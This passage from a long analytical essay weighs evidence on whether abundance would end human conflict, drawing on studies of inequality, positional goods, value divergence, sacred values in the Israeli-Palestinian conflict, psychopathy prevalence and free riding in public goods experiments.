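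The reversal could partly be due to differences in the evidence, since the farmers' figures come from injured skeletons and the foragers' from reports of killings. Still, McCool and colleagues have a good reason to doubt that hunger explains most violence. If people fought because they were starving, women and older men should fight too, but raiding parties consist mostly of young men.

Modern homicide rates also vary with more than absolute poverty. *US homicide rates increase when resources are scarce and unequally distributed* (McCool and Codding, 2023) compared the 50 US states in 18 of the years between 1990 and 2020. Homicide rates were highest where poverty and inequality were both high, and a model combining the two accounted for about 47% of the variation. This is only a correlation, and because the same 50 states recur every year, the study has far fewer than 900 independent cases.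 But if inequality does contribute to homicide, a state could grow richer and still have some of the killings that inequality causes.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

A growing economy can give everyone a better house, but it can't put everyone in the top tenth of earners. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the British economist Fred Hirsch drew attention to positional goods, whose worth depends on having more of them than others have. One person who stands on tiptoe at a parade sees better, but if everyone does it, their feet all hurt and nobody sees any better.

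The American economist Robert Frank has argued that such contests waste a great deal of money. For example, parents may outbid one another for houses near the best school, but the school still admits the same number of children. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues that people who spend to get ahead can do others great harm beyond hurt feelings, and proposes a tax modelled on pollution charges. Such a tax treats the contest much as Hardin treated parking, by making it more expensive to compete. This can save everyone money, but some people will still rank below others.

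In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway questioned 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to measure how much people care about their position relative to others. In one question, respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% chose the $50,000 income.

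The answers varied with the good, according to *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias that summarises the results. In the 1998 survey, respondents cared most about relative position in attractiveness and intelligence, and least in vacation time. In a follow-up that Solnick and Hemenway published in 2005, health and safety were among the goods for which relative position mattered least. Income made no significant difference to people's answers, so there was no sign that richer respondents cared less about relative position. In a later survey reported by the University of Vermont, Solnick found that Americans wanted to be just ahead of their neighbours.

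The choices in Solnick and Hemenway's survey were hypothetical and had no consequences for the respondents, and staff and students at one school of public health are an unusual group. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects the survey evidence altogether and argues that people's real choices show that they care about what they can buy. Migration partly supports this view. Millions of people have moved from poor countries to rich ones, where they earn more but often rank lower, although they may still compare themselves with the people back home. Even in the survey, 52% chose the higher income, so many people probably want both money and rank, in proportions that nobody has measured well.

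### What do people want once they have enough?

*Values weren't complex once*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that abundance makes people's goals diverge and gives them more to disagree about. On this account, early humans wanted food, sex and victory over their rivals, and scarcity kept those wants simple. The same drives persist after people have met the needs behind them, but what they then pursue depends on accidents of taste and culture. A well-fed person, for example, wants a particular flavour rather than just a meal.

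One commenter answered that different tastes in food cause no conflict, because each person can eat what they like. Differences can even help, as when the two villages swapped land for water. They cause conflict mainly when everyone has to live with the same outcome. The post's author replied that moral values diverge in the same way, and that whether people give animals' lives a little weight or none makes a huge practical difference.

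Another commenter thought that random tastes were the wrong explanation. In this commenter's view, people who have material comfort still lack mostly status, and the desire for it is as basic as hunger but much harder to satisfy for everyone. The foragers in rich environments fit this view, since McCool and colleagues think they fought over status long before modern abundance. But vacation time and health were among the least positional goods in Solnick and Hemenway's surveys, so "mostly" is probably too strong.

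The author conceded that status matters but pointed out that people compete for it in many fields, such as tennis, video games and academic research, so there can be more winners. The commenter objected that many small contests still add up to zero if every winner displaces a loser, unless the winners care more about their contests than the losers do. A chess champion who is indifferent to tennis and a tennis champion who is indifferent to chess can both feel that they have the higher status. This works less well for wealth and political power, which people need for almost everything else they want.

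### Satiable and insatiable wants

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers a future in which advanced AI has multiplied the wealth of those who run society by millions or even billions. It begins with the hopeful argument that even people who care only slightly about others would probably eventually spend most of their extra wealth on them. Selfish wants usually fade as people satisfy them, since a tenth car adds little for someone with nine. Altruistic wants fade more slowly, because saving a tenth life can matter as much as saving the first.

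Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that spending will shift towards the wants that are slowest to be satisfied, but say these wants need not be altruistic. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want a thousand more happy copies of themselves. Others might collect galaxies, build endless shrines to themselves, or try to own more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival. Ideological goals can be just as hard to satisfy without benefiting anyone.

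Moorhouse and MacAskill also look at how the very rich behave today. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill rightly treat this as weak evidence, because some billionaires may give away much more later, and people a million times richer might behave differently.

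A calculation shows which conflicts growth would remove. Suppose Ana's benefit is the base-2 logarithm of her wealth, so each doubling adds one point, while Ben's benefit equals his wealth. Both start with 50 units of wealth. Doubling their wealth raises Ana's benefit from 5.64 points to 6.64 and Ben's from 50 to 100. Each has an equally rich neighbour and is tempted to take some of that neighbour's wealth. The table gives the points each would gain by doing so.

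| Wealth of each person | Ana takes 10 units | Ben takes 10 units | Ana takes a fifth of her neighbour's wealth | Ben takes a fifth of his neighbour's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 10 | 0.26 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 10 | 0.26 | 20 |
| 50,000 | 0.0003 | 10 | 0.26 | 10,000 |

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 50 units, and a fight would cause Ana to lose 0.2 points and Ben to lose 5 units. Both would gain by fighting over 10 units. If their holdings doubled, Ana would no longer gain, but Ben would still gain however rich he became. Allen and colleagues use similar reasoning when they suggest that people with plenty are more tolerant of theft.

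But Ana stays peaceful only if the prize stays the same size. If it grows with the economy, taking a fifth of her neighbour's wealth is worth 0.26 points to her at every level of wealth, so she would still fight for it. Abundance can end her quarrels over a well or a field, but she would still want a larger share of the whole. That conflict could disappear only if she reached a point where she had enough. Ben's conflict over shares gets worse, because each time the economy doubles, so does what he stands to gain.

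Most people probably resemble Ana in some of their wants and Ben in others. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this makes the timing of a bargain matter. People who struck a deal today might settle for the comforts they still lack. If they waited until they were rich enough to take comfort for granted, they would be bargaining over wants that no amount of wealth could fully satisfy.

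## How far do people's values differ, and which will they refuse to trade?

People can bargain over wants that wealth doesn't satisfy, but the terms depend on what each side values and what it is willing to give up. If most people hold similar values, a collective decision system can use them as a basis for agreement. Shared values may not help, though, if people rank them differently or refuse to trade one for another.

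### Do people agree about what matters?

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared how people in 63 nations rank ten broad types of value. Respondents rated dozens of specific values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed) to 7 (supremely important). The main evidence came from 13 roughly representative samples of 170 to 3,120 people. The study checked these results against samples of about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 19,000 students in 54.

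Benevolence (being helpful, honest and loyal to the people one is close to) ranked first. Self-direction and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) came next, and power came last. Each nation's ratings correlated on average at 0.92 with those of the other nations in the main set, where 1 is perfect agreement. The figure was 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students, but 0.73 for African students. The black African samples ranked conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight, although unreliable answers may explain part of the gap in a few of these samples.

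These are correlations between national averages, which can match even when citizens disagree. Suppose that in each of two countries half the citizens rate security 6, freedom 4 and power 1, while the other half rate security 4, freedom 6 and power 1. The averages in both countries are 5, 5 and 1, so they correlate perfectly, but citizens within each country will disagree over any law that trades freedom for security. Even two citizens from opposite camps have a correlation of 0.68, because both rate power low. Schwartz and Bardi's own data contain a milder case, in which the average ratings of teachers and students correlated at 0.93 but differed significantly on eight of the ten types.

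Moral rules show a similar mixture of agreement and disagreement. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* describes the theory of morality-as-cooperation, which treats morals as solutions to recurring problems of living together. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, bravery, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property. Its proponents searched ethnographies of 60 societies for moral judgments about these seven behaviours and found 962, of which 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for stealing openly, because it showed that he feared nobody.

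The test somewhat favored the theory, because it counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. The evidence was also uneven, with approval of respecting property found in 54 societies but approval of dividing disputed goods in only nine, perhaps because ethnographers seldom wrote about dividing goods. A later computer analysis again found most of the seven morals in most societies. Critics object that the list is incomplete, since people also have strong moral views about purity, sex and the treatment of the dead.

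Societies can agree on such a list and still rank the values on it differently. The researchers recorded only whether a society approved of a behaviour, but their impression was that some societies put family before the wider group while others did the reverse, and that some demanded revenge where others cared more about keeping the peace. Shared values can even cause conflict, as when two nations go to war because both admire loyalty and courage in battle.

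### Are values moving apart?

The World Values Survey has asked national samples the same questions since 1981. Answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries show that national averages moved apart on 27 of 40 questions between 1981 and 2022. The spread between countries, measured by the standard deviation, grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on whether euthanasia is, and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. In the first surveys of Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. By the latest surveys, the share had fallen to 18% in Australia and risen to 49% in Pakistan.

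The overall trend is much weaker than these examples suggest. Most of the growth in differences between countries' values came in the earlier surveys. Among 33 countries with data from three decades, values differed more in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but did not differ more in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Neighbouring countries became more alike. Disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, which matters because most elections, courts and legislatures serve a single country.

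Richer countries have more distinctive values, which could mean that abundance makes people's goals diverge, but the link holds in Europe and not in Asia or Africa. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. Over the same period, acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half.

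This is consistent with Schwartz and Bardi, who asked people about principles for their own lives, while the answers that diverged most were about how other people may live and what children should learn. Two people who both prize benevolence and self-direction can still disagree about euthanasia if one sees it as a mercy and the other as a danger to the frail.

### How much of the disagreement is real?

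Some disputes that look like value conflicts are partly about facts. Suppose one citizen opposes assisted dying because she expects relatives to put pressure on the old, and another supports it because he does not. Records from places that already permit it might bring them closer. To separate the two kinds of disagreement, a researcher could ask each citizen what they would support if the other's predictions came true. Any disagreement that remained would be about values. There is no good estimate of how much political conflict would remain. People who favour a policy tend to believe the factual claims that support it.

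People also overestimate how extreme their opponents are. *The ties that bind*, a commentary on the World Values Survey, argues that commentators and political elites exaggerate differences in values. In *The Perception Gap* (2019), the research group More in Common reported that American Democrats and Republicans believed about 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when the true figure was about 30%.

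Correcting people's mistakes about what others think can change what they do. In a 2020 study, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. Men who learned the true figure were more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. This worked only because most of the men already agreed with one another.

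### Values without a common scale

Some conflicts between values would remain even if everyone knew all the facts, because even one person can feel torn between them. The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that liberty, equality, justice and mercy are each worth having for their own sake but cannot all be had in full. Complete freedom for the strong, for example, leaves the weak unprotected. Berlin thought some goals are better than others, but that no single master value ranks all the good ones, a view called value pluralism. If he was right, two decent and well-informed people can weigh the same goods differently without either making a mistake. Rawls likewise expected reasonable people in a free society to keep disagreeing.

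Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. He found neither option better. If they had been equal, any small improvement to one should have decided the matter. But a slightly better chance of being useful in the war would probably have left him just as torn, so the options weren't equal. A minority of philosophers reply that one option was better but the student couldn't tell which.

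The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that such options can still be compared. Her best-known example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to have been, but they aren't equal either, because a slightly more creative Mozart still wouldn't clearly be more creative than Michelangelo. Mozart was plainly more creative than a hopeless painter, though. Chang then imagines a series of painters, each a little better than the last, running from the hopeless one to Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that one small improvement could turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't. If she is right, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, and Chang says they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The weak point is the series of small steps, because many steps together can make a difference that no single step seems to make,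 as when grains of sand are added one at a time until there is a heap.

People who regard two outcomes as on a par can accept either, which makes them easier to bargain with. But judging deals one at a time can leave them worse off. Suppose a town considers its large park on a par with a library, and the library on a par with a slightly smaller park. It could swap the large park for the library and later swap the library for the smaller park. Neither swap makes the town worse off in its own judgment, but together they leave it with a smaller park than it had at the start.

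Public bodies face hard choices of this kind too. Wang describes a simulation of American rules for allocating donated livers. Sending livers further gives very sick patients a more equal chance wherever they live, but longer journeys can damage the organs. Researchers could use the simulation to eliminate any rule that did worse than another on every count, but not to determine how many deaths a gain in equality would justify. They left that choice to policymakers. A formula that gives each goal a fixed weight will always produce a ranking, even when the people who set the weights have no settled view.

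### Trades that people find offensive

Sartre's student was willing to compare his options, but people may object to the comparison itself when it involves a sacred value, which they refuse to exchange for material benefits. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock calls the exchange of a sacred value for an ordinary one, such as money, a taboo trade-off. In an experiment that Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, participants judged a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant to save a boy or on other things the hospital needed. They condemned an administrator who chose the hospital's other needs. They also thought less of one who saved the boy after long thought than of one who did so at once. When the choice was between two sick children, they thought better of an administrator who took a long time to decide.

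In such experiments people often gave way quite easily, so some researchers concluded that their values were only "pseudosacred". But most participants were North American students with no personal stake in the outcome. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) put the question to people in the middle of a real conflict: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the Palestinian students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

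Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises at issue. The researchers classed people as moral absolutists if they rejected a compromise no matter how much their own people would gain from it. This described 46% of the settlers on giving up land, 54% of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and roughly 80% of the refugees on the right of return.

Each group took part in two experiments. The researchers randomly assigned a third of the participants to a basic two-state peace deal, a third to the same deal with an added material benefit, and a third to the same deal with a symbolic concession by the other side.

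| Group | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Settlers | Israel recognises the right of return as legitimate but takes in no refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
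| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it sees as its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, and refugees settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate |
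| Students | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

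The material benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among participants who were not absolutists, as economists would expect, but increased both among absolutists. If absolutists simply put an infinite price on Jerusalem, they would refuse to sell it, but an extra $1,000 a year should not affect their anger.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that a Palestinian student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, they cut the odds of intense support for violence to a quarter. If 20 in 100 people would have reacted intensely to the basic deal, halving the odds leaves about 11 and quartering them leaves about 6. The concessions did not make participants more confident that the deal would work, so greater confidence probably doesn't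 explain the change.

Israeli and Palestinian leaders set similar conditions in interviews in 2006. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, wanted Israel to apologise for the Palestinian tragedy of 1948 before any talks about the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt Hamas had recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

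### How strong is the evidence?

The experiment concerned issues with real stakes, but the deals were hypothetical, so participants' answers had no consequences. It measured outrage and support for violence, and a person who becomes less angry about a deal may still vote against it. Some figures on violence were participants' predictions of how their own side would react. The researchers used a lenient statistical test that counts only differences in the predicted direction, and even so the general fall in settlers' support for violence was just short of the usual standard for significance (P = 0.06). They assigned the deals at random but could not assign sacred values, so absolutists may have differed from the others in other ways, such as religious belief.

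It is also unclear whether the absolutists were offended by any material gain or only by a gain that looked like payment for surrender. If it was only the latter, they might accept aid that donors arrange separately from the treaty, but the experiment didn't test this.

Much of the later support comes from the same researchers. A 2010 study of Iranians, which had three of the same authors, found that material incentives increased anger among the small minority who regarded the country's nuclear programme as sacred. In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) extends the idea to whole wars, citing Britain's refusal to negotiate with Germany in May 1940 as an example. Atran acknowledges that self-interest could also explain the refusal, since Britain had little reason to trust Hitler to keep an agreement.

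Evidence from Cyprus seems to point the other way. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025) cites research in which offers such as monetary compensation raised support for a peace agreement among both Greek and Turkish Cypriots. The two results are compatible if most Cypriots did not regard the disputed issues as sacred, because material benefits also worked on the non-absolutists in the 2007 experiment.

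Sacredness also seems to come in degrees. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* measured how sacred people considered their position on gun rights. Their answers on a seven-point scale predicted their willingness to sacrifice themselves better than their answers to a yes-or-no question did. Ginges and colleagues' division of people into absolutists and others is therefore probably too sharp.

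What people will do for a sacred value can change as well. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* reports on about 30 supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda. When they learned that their peers were less willing to fight and die for a cause, they became less willing themselves, though also outraged at their peers. The size of the drop did not differ detectably between sacred and other values. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, 38 participants were at first more willing to fight for sacred values than for others. The researchers then made some of them feel socially excluded, and those participants became more willing to fight for the values that weren't sacred. Both samples are small and made up of people chosen for their extreme views, as *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* warns, so they may reveal little about ordinary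 voters.

### Do sacred values rule out a deal?

Whether a sacred value prevents a deal depends on what the other side wants. Suppose Upper, one of the two villages on the river, has a shrine that it won't give up for any amount of land or water. If Lower doesn't want the shrine, the villages can swap land for water as before. If Lower wants the site for a mill, it can build the mill somewhere else and ask for extra water in return. Trade in goods fails only if Lower also insists on having the shrine and neither village will share it. Theorists of war call such a prize indivisible.

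Upper therefore has a reason to call things sacred when they aren't, because that removes them from the negotiation without requiring a concession in return. Refugees answering a survey have less to gain from bluffing than a negotiator does, which is one reason to take the 2007 results seriously.

When both sides hold the same thing sacred, the most promising approach is to appeal to another value. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod think reframing the issues can overcome some of the barriers to a settlement. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found that non-religious Israelis could change their attitudes after reading that the conflict threatened Israel's democracy, though the message did not work on every audience. Political opponents may also share more values than party politics suggests. According to *Omission and Compromise*, Italians across the left, centre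 and right could be equally unwilling to compromise on moral concerns about individuals, such as care and fairness, but they differed over values that bind groups together, such as loyalty and authority.

Cavatorta and colleagues looked for deals that both Palestinians and Israelis would prefer to the status quo. In spring 2022 they surveyed representative samples of 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis. They described eight possible changes, including a Palestinian state, an end to settlement building and new water rights. Each change could be in or out of a deal, which makes 256 possible deals. Each person ranked eight of these deals along with the status quo, and the researchers used the rankings to estimate how much each side valued each change.

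On average, both sides preferred 55 of the 256 deals to the status quo. All 55 included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, the change that Israelis wanted most. This fits the finding that symbolic concessions matter, since recognition moves no border and costs no money. Practical benefits mattered too. The deal with the largest joint gain combined recognition with free movement, access to holy sites and the release of prisoners. It left out a Palestinian state and allowed settlement building to continue, so a deal that both sides prefer to the status quo can still leave a central grievance in place.

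The survey predates the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, and violence seems to make agreement harder. Israelis who had experienced the earlier violence shared less than a third as many acceptable deals with Palestinians as other Israelis did. The method also assumes that people will trade any one change for another, which absolutists refuse to do, and the averages don't show how many such people there are. One Israeli in four ranked the status quo above all eight deals they saw, and the survey can't show whether a different offer would have moved them.

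## How much harm can an antisocial minority do to cooperation?

People with rival values may still keep an agreement once they have made one. The pessimist's third premise is about the free riders and spiteful people who won't. How much harm they do depends on how many there are and how much each can do alone.

### How common is psychopathy?

Psychologists have estimated how many people are psychopaths, though nobody has counted antisocial people directly. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotion, lack of remorse and a readiness to deceive. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% were psychopaths. The estimate was 1.2% in studies that used the strictest instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or a version of it, and 5.4% in the others.

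An assessor using the full checklist interviews the person, reads their files and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. A total of 30 or more out of 40 usually counts as psychopathy. The psychologist Robert Hare developed the checklist in research on prisoners, and some items concern juvenile delinquency and breaches of parole, so a callous person who has stayed out of trouble scores lower. Most of the other studies used personality questionnaires, on which such a person can still score highly.

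The gap also reflects who took part. The rate was 1.9% in community samples, 8.1% among students and 12.9% among employees of certain organisations, though the last figure comes from only 668 people. The students all answered questionnaires, which raises the questionnaire average. Once the researchers allowed for sample type, the difference between instruments fell just short of statistical significance. The checklist's figure may also be slightly too low, because one of its samples left out men with antisocial personality disorder.

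Most evidence suggests that psychopathy is an extreme form of ordinary personality traits. If so, the number of psychopaths depends on the cutoff researchers choose. Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*, applied six definitions to 682 people. About 0.55% counted as psychopaths when most definitions required three quarters of the relevant traits, and about 1.65% when they required 60%. The participants were friends and relatives of psychology students who had agreed to help, so the sample may have missed some uncooperative people.

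Psychopathy is also different from a wish to hurt people. Someone who feels no remorse may not care what others lose, and so be more like the greedy village on the river than the spiteful one. Hervey Cleckley, the American psychiatrist whose work in the 1940s shaped the modern concept, held that some psychopaths never commit a crime and that many criminals are not psychopaths.

### Who commits violent crime?

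Criminal records measure harm more directly. *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) traced the convictions of 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. By the end of 2004, 3.9% of them had a conviction for a violent crime. The 1% with three or more such convictions accounted for 63% of all violent crime convictions, and the 0.1% with eleven or more accounted for 20%.

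This 1% was bound to have more than its share because the researchers selected it by counting convictions. But luck doesn't explain the whole pattern. Of the people with one violent conviction, 44% were convicted of another violent crime. That share rose to 59% after a second conviction and 68% after a third. If all offenders were equally dangerous, the risk would not rise like this. Falk and colleagues calculate that stopping every offender after a third conviction would have prevented 53% of the convictions.

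Only about one in ten of the persistent offenders had a hospital diagnosis of any personality disorder, while about a third had a diagnosis of a substance use disorder. Hospital records miss people who were never admitted, so both shares are probably too low. Still, persistent offenders and psychopaths are not the same group, and some of the offenders had treatable problems. The study covers only crimes that led to convictions and leaves out sexual offences, first-generation immigrants and any measure of poverty.

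### Does selection keep antisocial people rare?

Mealey (1995) argued in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* that natural selection maintains a small number of sociopaths, her term for much the same people. In her account, emotions such as guilt and love make people reliable partners, and others trust those who show them. A person who can fake these emotions can exploit that trust. Faking benefits the faker most when few people do it, because checking up on everyone is then a waste of effort.

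Suppose an honest person earns 10 points a year. A cheat earns 12 when 1% of people are cheats, 10 when 3% are and 8 when 5% are, because people become more careful as cheating spreads. If people who earn more points have more children, cheats become more common when they make up less than 3% of the population and rarer when they make up more. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

Mealey distinguished two routes to sociopathy. Primary sociopaths have a strong inherited disposition and should make up a small, fixed share of any society. Secondary sociopaths have a weaker disposition and turn to cheating after a bad childhood, so their number varies with social conditions. As evidence she cited twin studies in which genetic differences accounted for about 60% of the variation in repeated property crime. She also cited adoption studies in which children with both a criminal biological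 parent and a troubled adoptive home faced a risk far greater than the sum of the risks from each factor alone.

Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, called Mealey's evolutionary reasoning logically flawed and thought she had read too much into the genetic studies. A later commentary, *The sociobiology of sociopathy* (Crusio, 2004), argued that at least one other hypothesis explains the data equally well. According to *Putting cognition into sociopathy* (1995), the distinction between the two types starts to break down in Mealey's own evidence, where she equates primary sociopaths with chronic offenders despite having said that sociopaths might be only a third of such offenders.

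The genetic evidence only weakly supports the theory, because a trait can be heritable without selection favouring its extremes. Height is heritable, and there will always be a tallest 1%, whether or not being very tall helps people have children. Mealey herself thought the disposition to sociopathy varied across the population much as height does. Either explanation implies that some highly antisocial people will always exist, which is enough to support the pessimist's argument. But only Mealey's theory implies that their share of the population would recover if a society reduced it.

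### What one free rider does to a group

Economists study free riding with the public goods game. In the usual version, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including those who gave nothing. A player who contributes one token therefore loses 0.6, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. The table shows what happens when each player gives either everything or nothing.

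| Free riders in the group | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | – |
| 1 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 |
| 4 | – | 20 |

Contributors still end with more than their original 20 tokens if there is one free rider, but with two they would have done better to keep them.

To find out how people respond to one another, experimenters ask each player how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. In the first such study, published in 2001, about half of the 44 participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and nearly a third were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) combined 17 replications, which had more than 7,000 observations in total. Conditional cooperators were again the largest group, with an average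 share of 62%, and free riders were common, but very few people gave generously regardless of what others did.

The share of free riders depends on how they are defined. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) surveyed 265 people in Hungary, most of them students. Under the usual definition, which counts only people who never give anything, 6.8% were free riders. The study also proposed counting everyone who consistently gives less than others, which raised the figure to 24%. The respondents were not playing for money, so their answers may overstate how much they would give. Even so, free riding is too common for psychopaths to account for all of it.

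Conditional cooperation is fragile because a single free rider can end it. Suppose three players each give whatever the other members gave on average in the round before, and a fourth always gives nothing. The three begin by giving all 20 of their tokens. In the second round, each sees that the others gave 20, 20 and 0, so each gives 13.3. In the third round they give 8.9, and by the ninth they give less than one token. Without the fourth player, the three would have kept giving 20.

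### Are the players confused?

Contributions usually fall in repeated games, but some researchers doubt this explanation. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), 845 participants played once with people and once with computers that contributed at random. The participants knew that giving to the computers would benefit no one else. Yet 69% gave more when the computers gave more, compared with 76% when playing with people. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, as someone who understood the game and cared about fairness would. Many of the others may have wrongly believed that matching the group would earn them more.

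Contributions in public-goods games may fall because players gradually learn that giving costs them money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, tested this with 616 participants, showing some only their own earnings and others only what their group had contributed. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points per round faster among those who saw their earnings. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion from 237 games.

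Confusion probably doesn't explain everything. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) found in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* that conditional cooperators matched other people's contributions only when doing so made the group better off. A confused player would have no reason to make that distinction. People may also be so used to cooperating with humans that they carry the habit over to machines.

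Whether a few free riders are to blame for the decline in cooperation depends on which side of this dispute is right. If most players want to cooperate but give up when others free ride, a group could save cooperation by keeping out a few free riders. If most are slowly learning that free riding benefits them, removing the worst offenders would only delay the decline, and the group would need to make free riding less rewarding.

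Battu and Rahwan (2023), in *Cooperation without punishment*, offer a more hopeful model, in which committed altruists keep conditional cooperators contributing. When 20 of 100 simulated players always gave, about 65% of the group cooperated, and with 30 altruists about 80% did. But in the Hungarian survey, only 1.5% of people were unconditional cooperators, so a real group is unlikely to have enough altruists.

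### When people punish the generous

Groups can also let members punish one another, and the graduated penalties in Ostrom's successful commons suggest this can work. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, a player could anonymously spend one token to take three from another member.

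| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Players everywhere punished free riders, but in some cities they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Cities with more of this antisocial punishment had much lower contributions (a correlation of −0.90).

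Revenge probably explains much of the punishment of contributors. Players who had lost tokens in one round were more likely to punish contributors in the next, perhaps guessing that contributors had punished them. Some may have disliked being made to look bad by comparison, and others may have wanted to finish ahead, since punishment cost the victim three times as much as the punisher. The label "antisocial" is a little unfair to a player who punished someone who had contributed the same amount, hoping that both would give more.

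Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where people more readily accepted tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. A comparison of 16 groups of students can't show which came first. But differences this large between students of similar age and class are hard to attribute to a fixed minority genetically disposed to antisocial behavior. They also suggest that private punishment works best where courts and police work well, so it is a poor substitute for them.

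In 2006 the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 German students choose between a group with sanctions and one without. At first only about a third chose sanctions. Over 30 rounds the sanction-free groups collapsed, and more than nine in ten players joined the groups with sanctions, where they contributed almost everything they had. Most free riders who switched began to contribute at once. The result may not carry over to places like Athens or Muscat, where the power to punish did not raise contributions. Moving to another country is also harder than switching groups in an experiment.

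### Reconciling people or containing them

The German free riders gained from the sanctions. A player in a fully cooperative group earns 32 tokens, less than the 44 a lone free rider earns but more than the 20 everyone gets when nobody contributes. So sanctions can reconcile free riders with the other players, in the sense that both gain, provided that cooperation would otherwise collapse.

They can't do the same for someone whose main wish is to see others suffer. A society can lock up a sadist or keep him away from victims, and he may obey, but he will judge himself worse off. Such containment protects other people without satisfying him, so an institution that does it well may still leave the conflict as deep as before.

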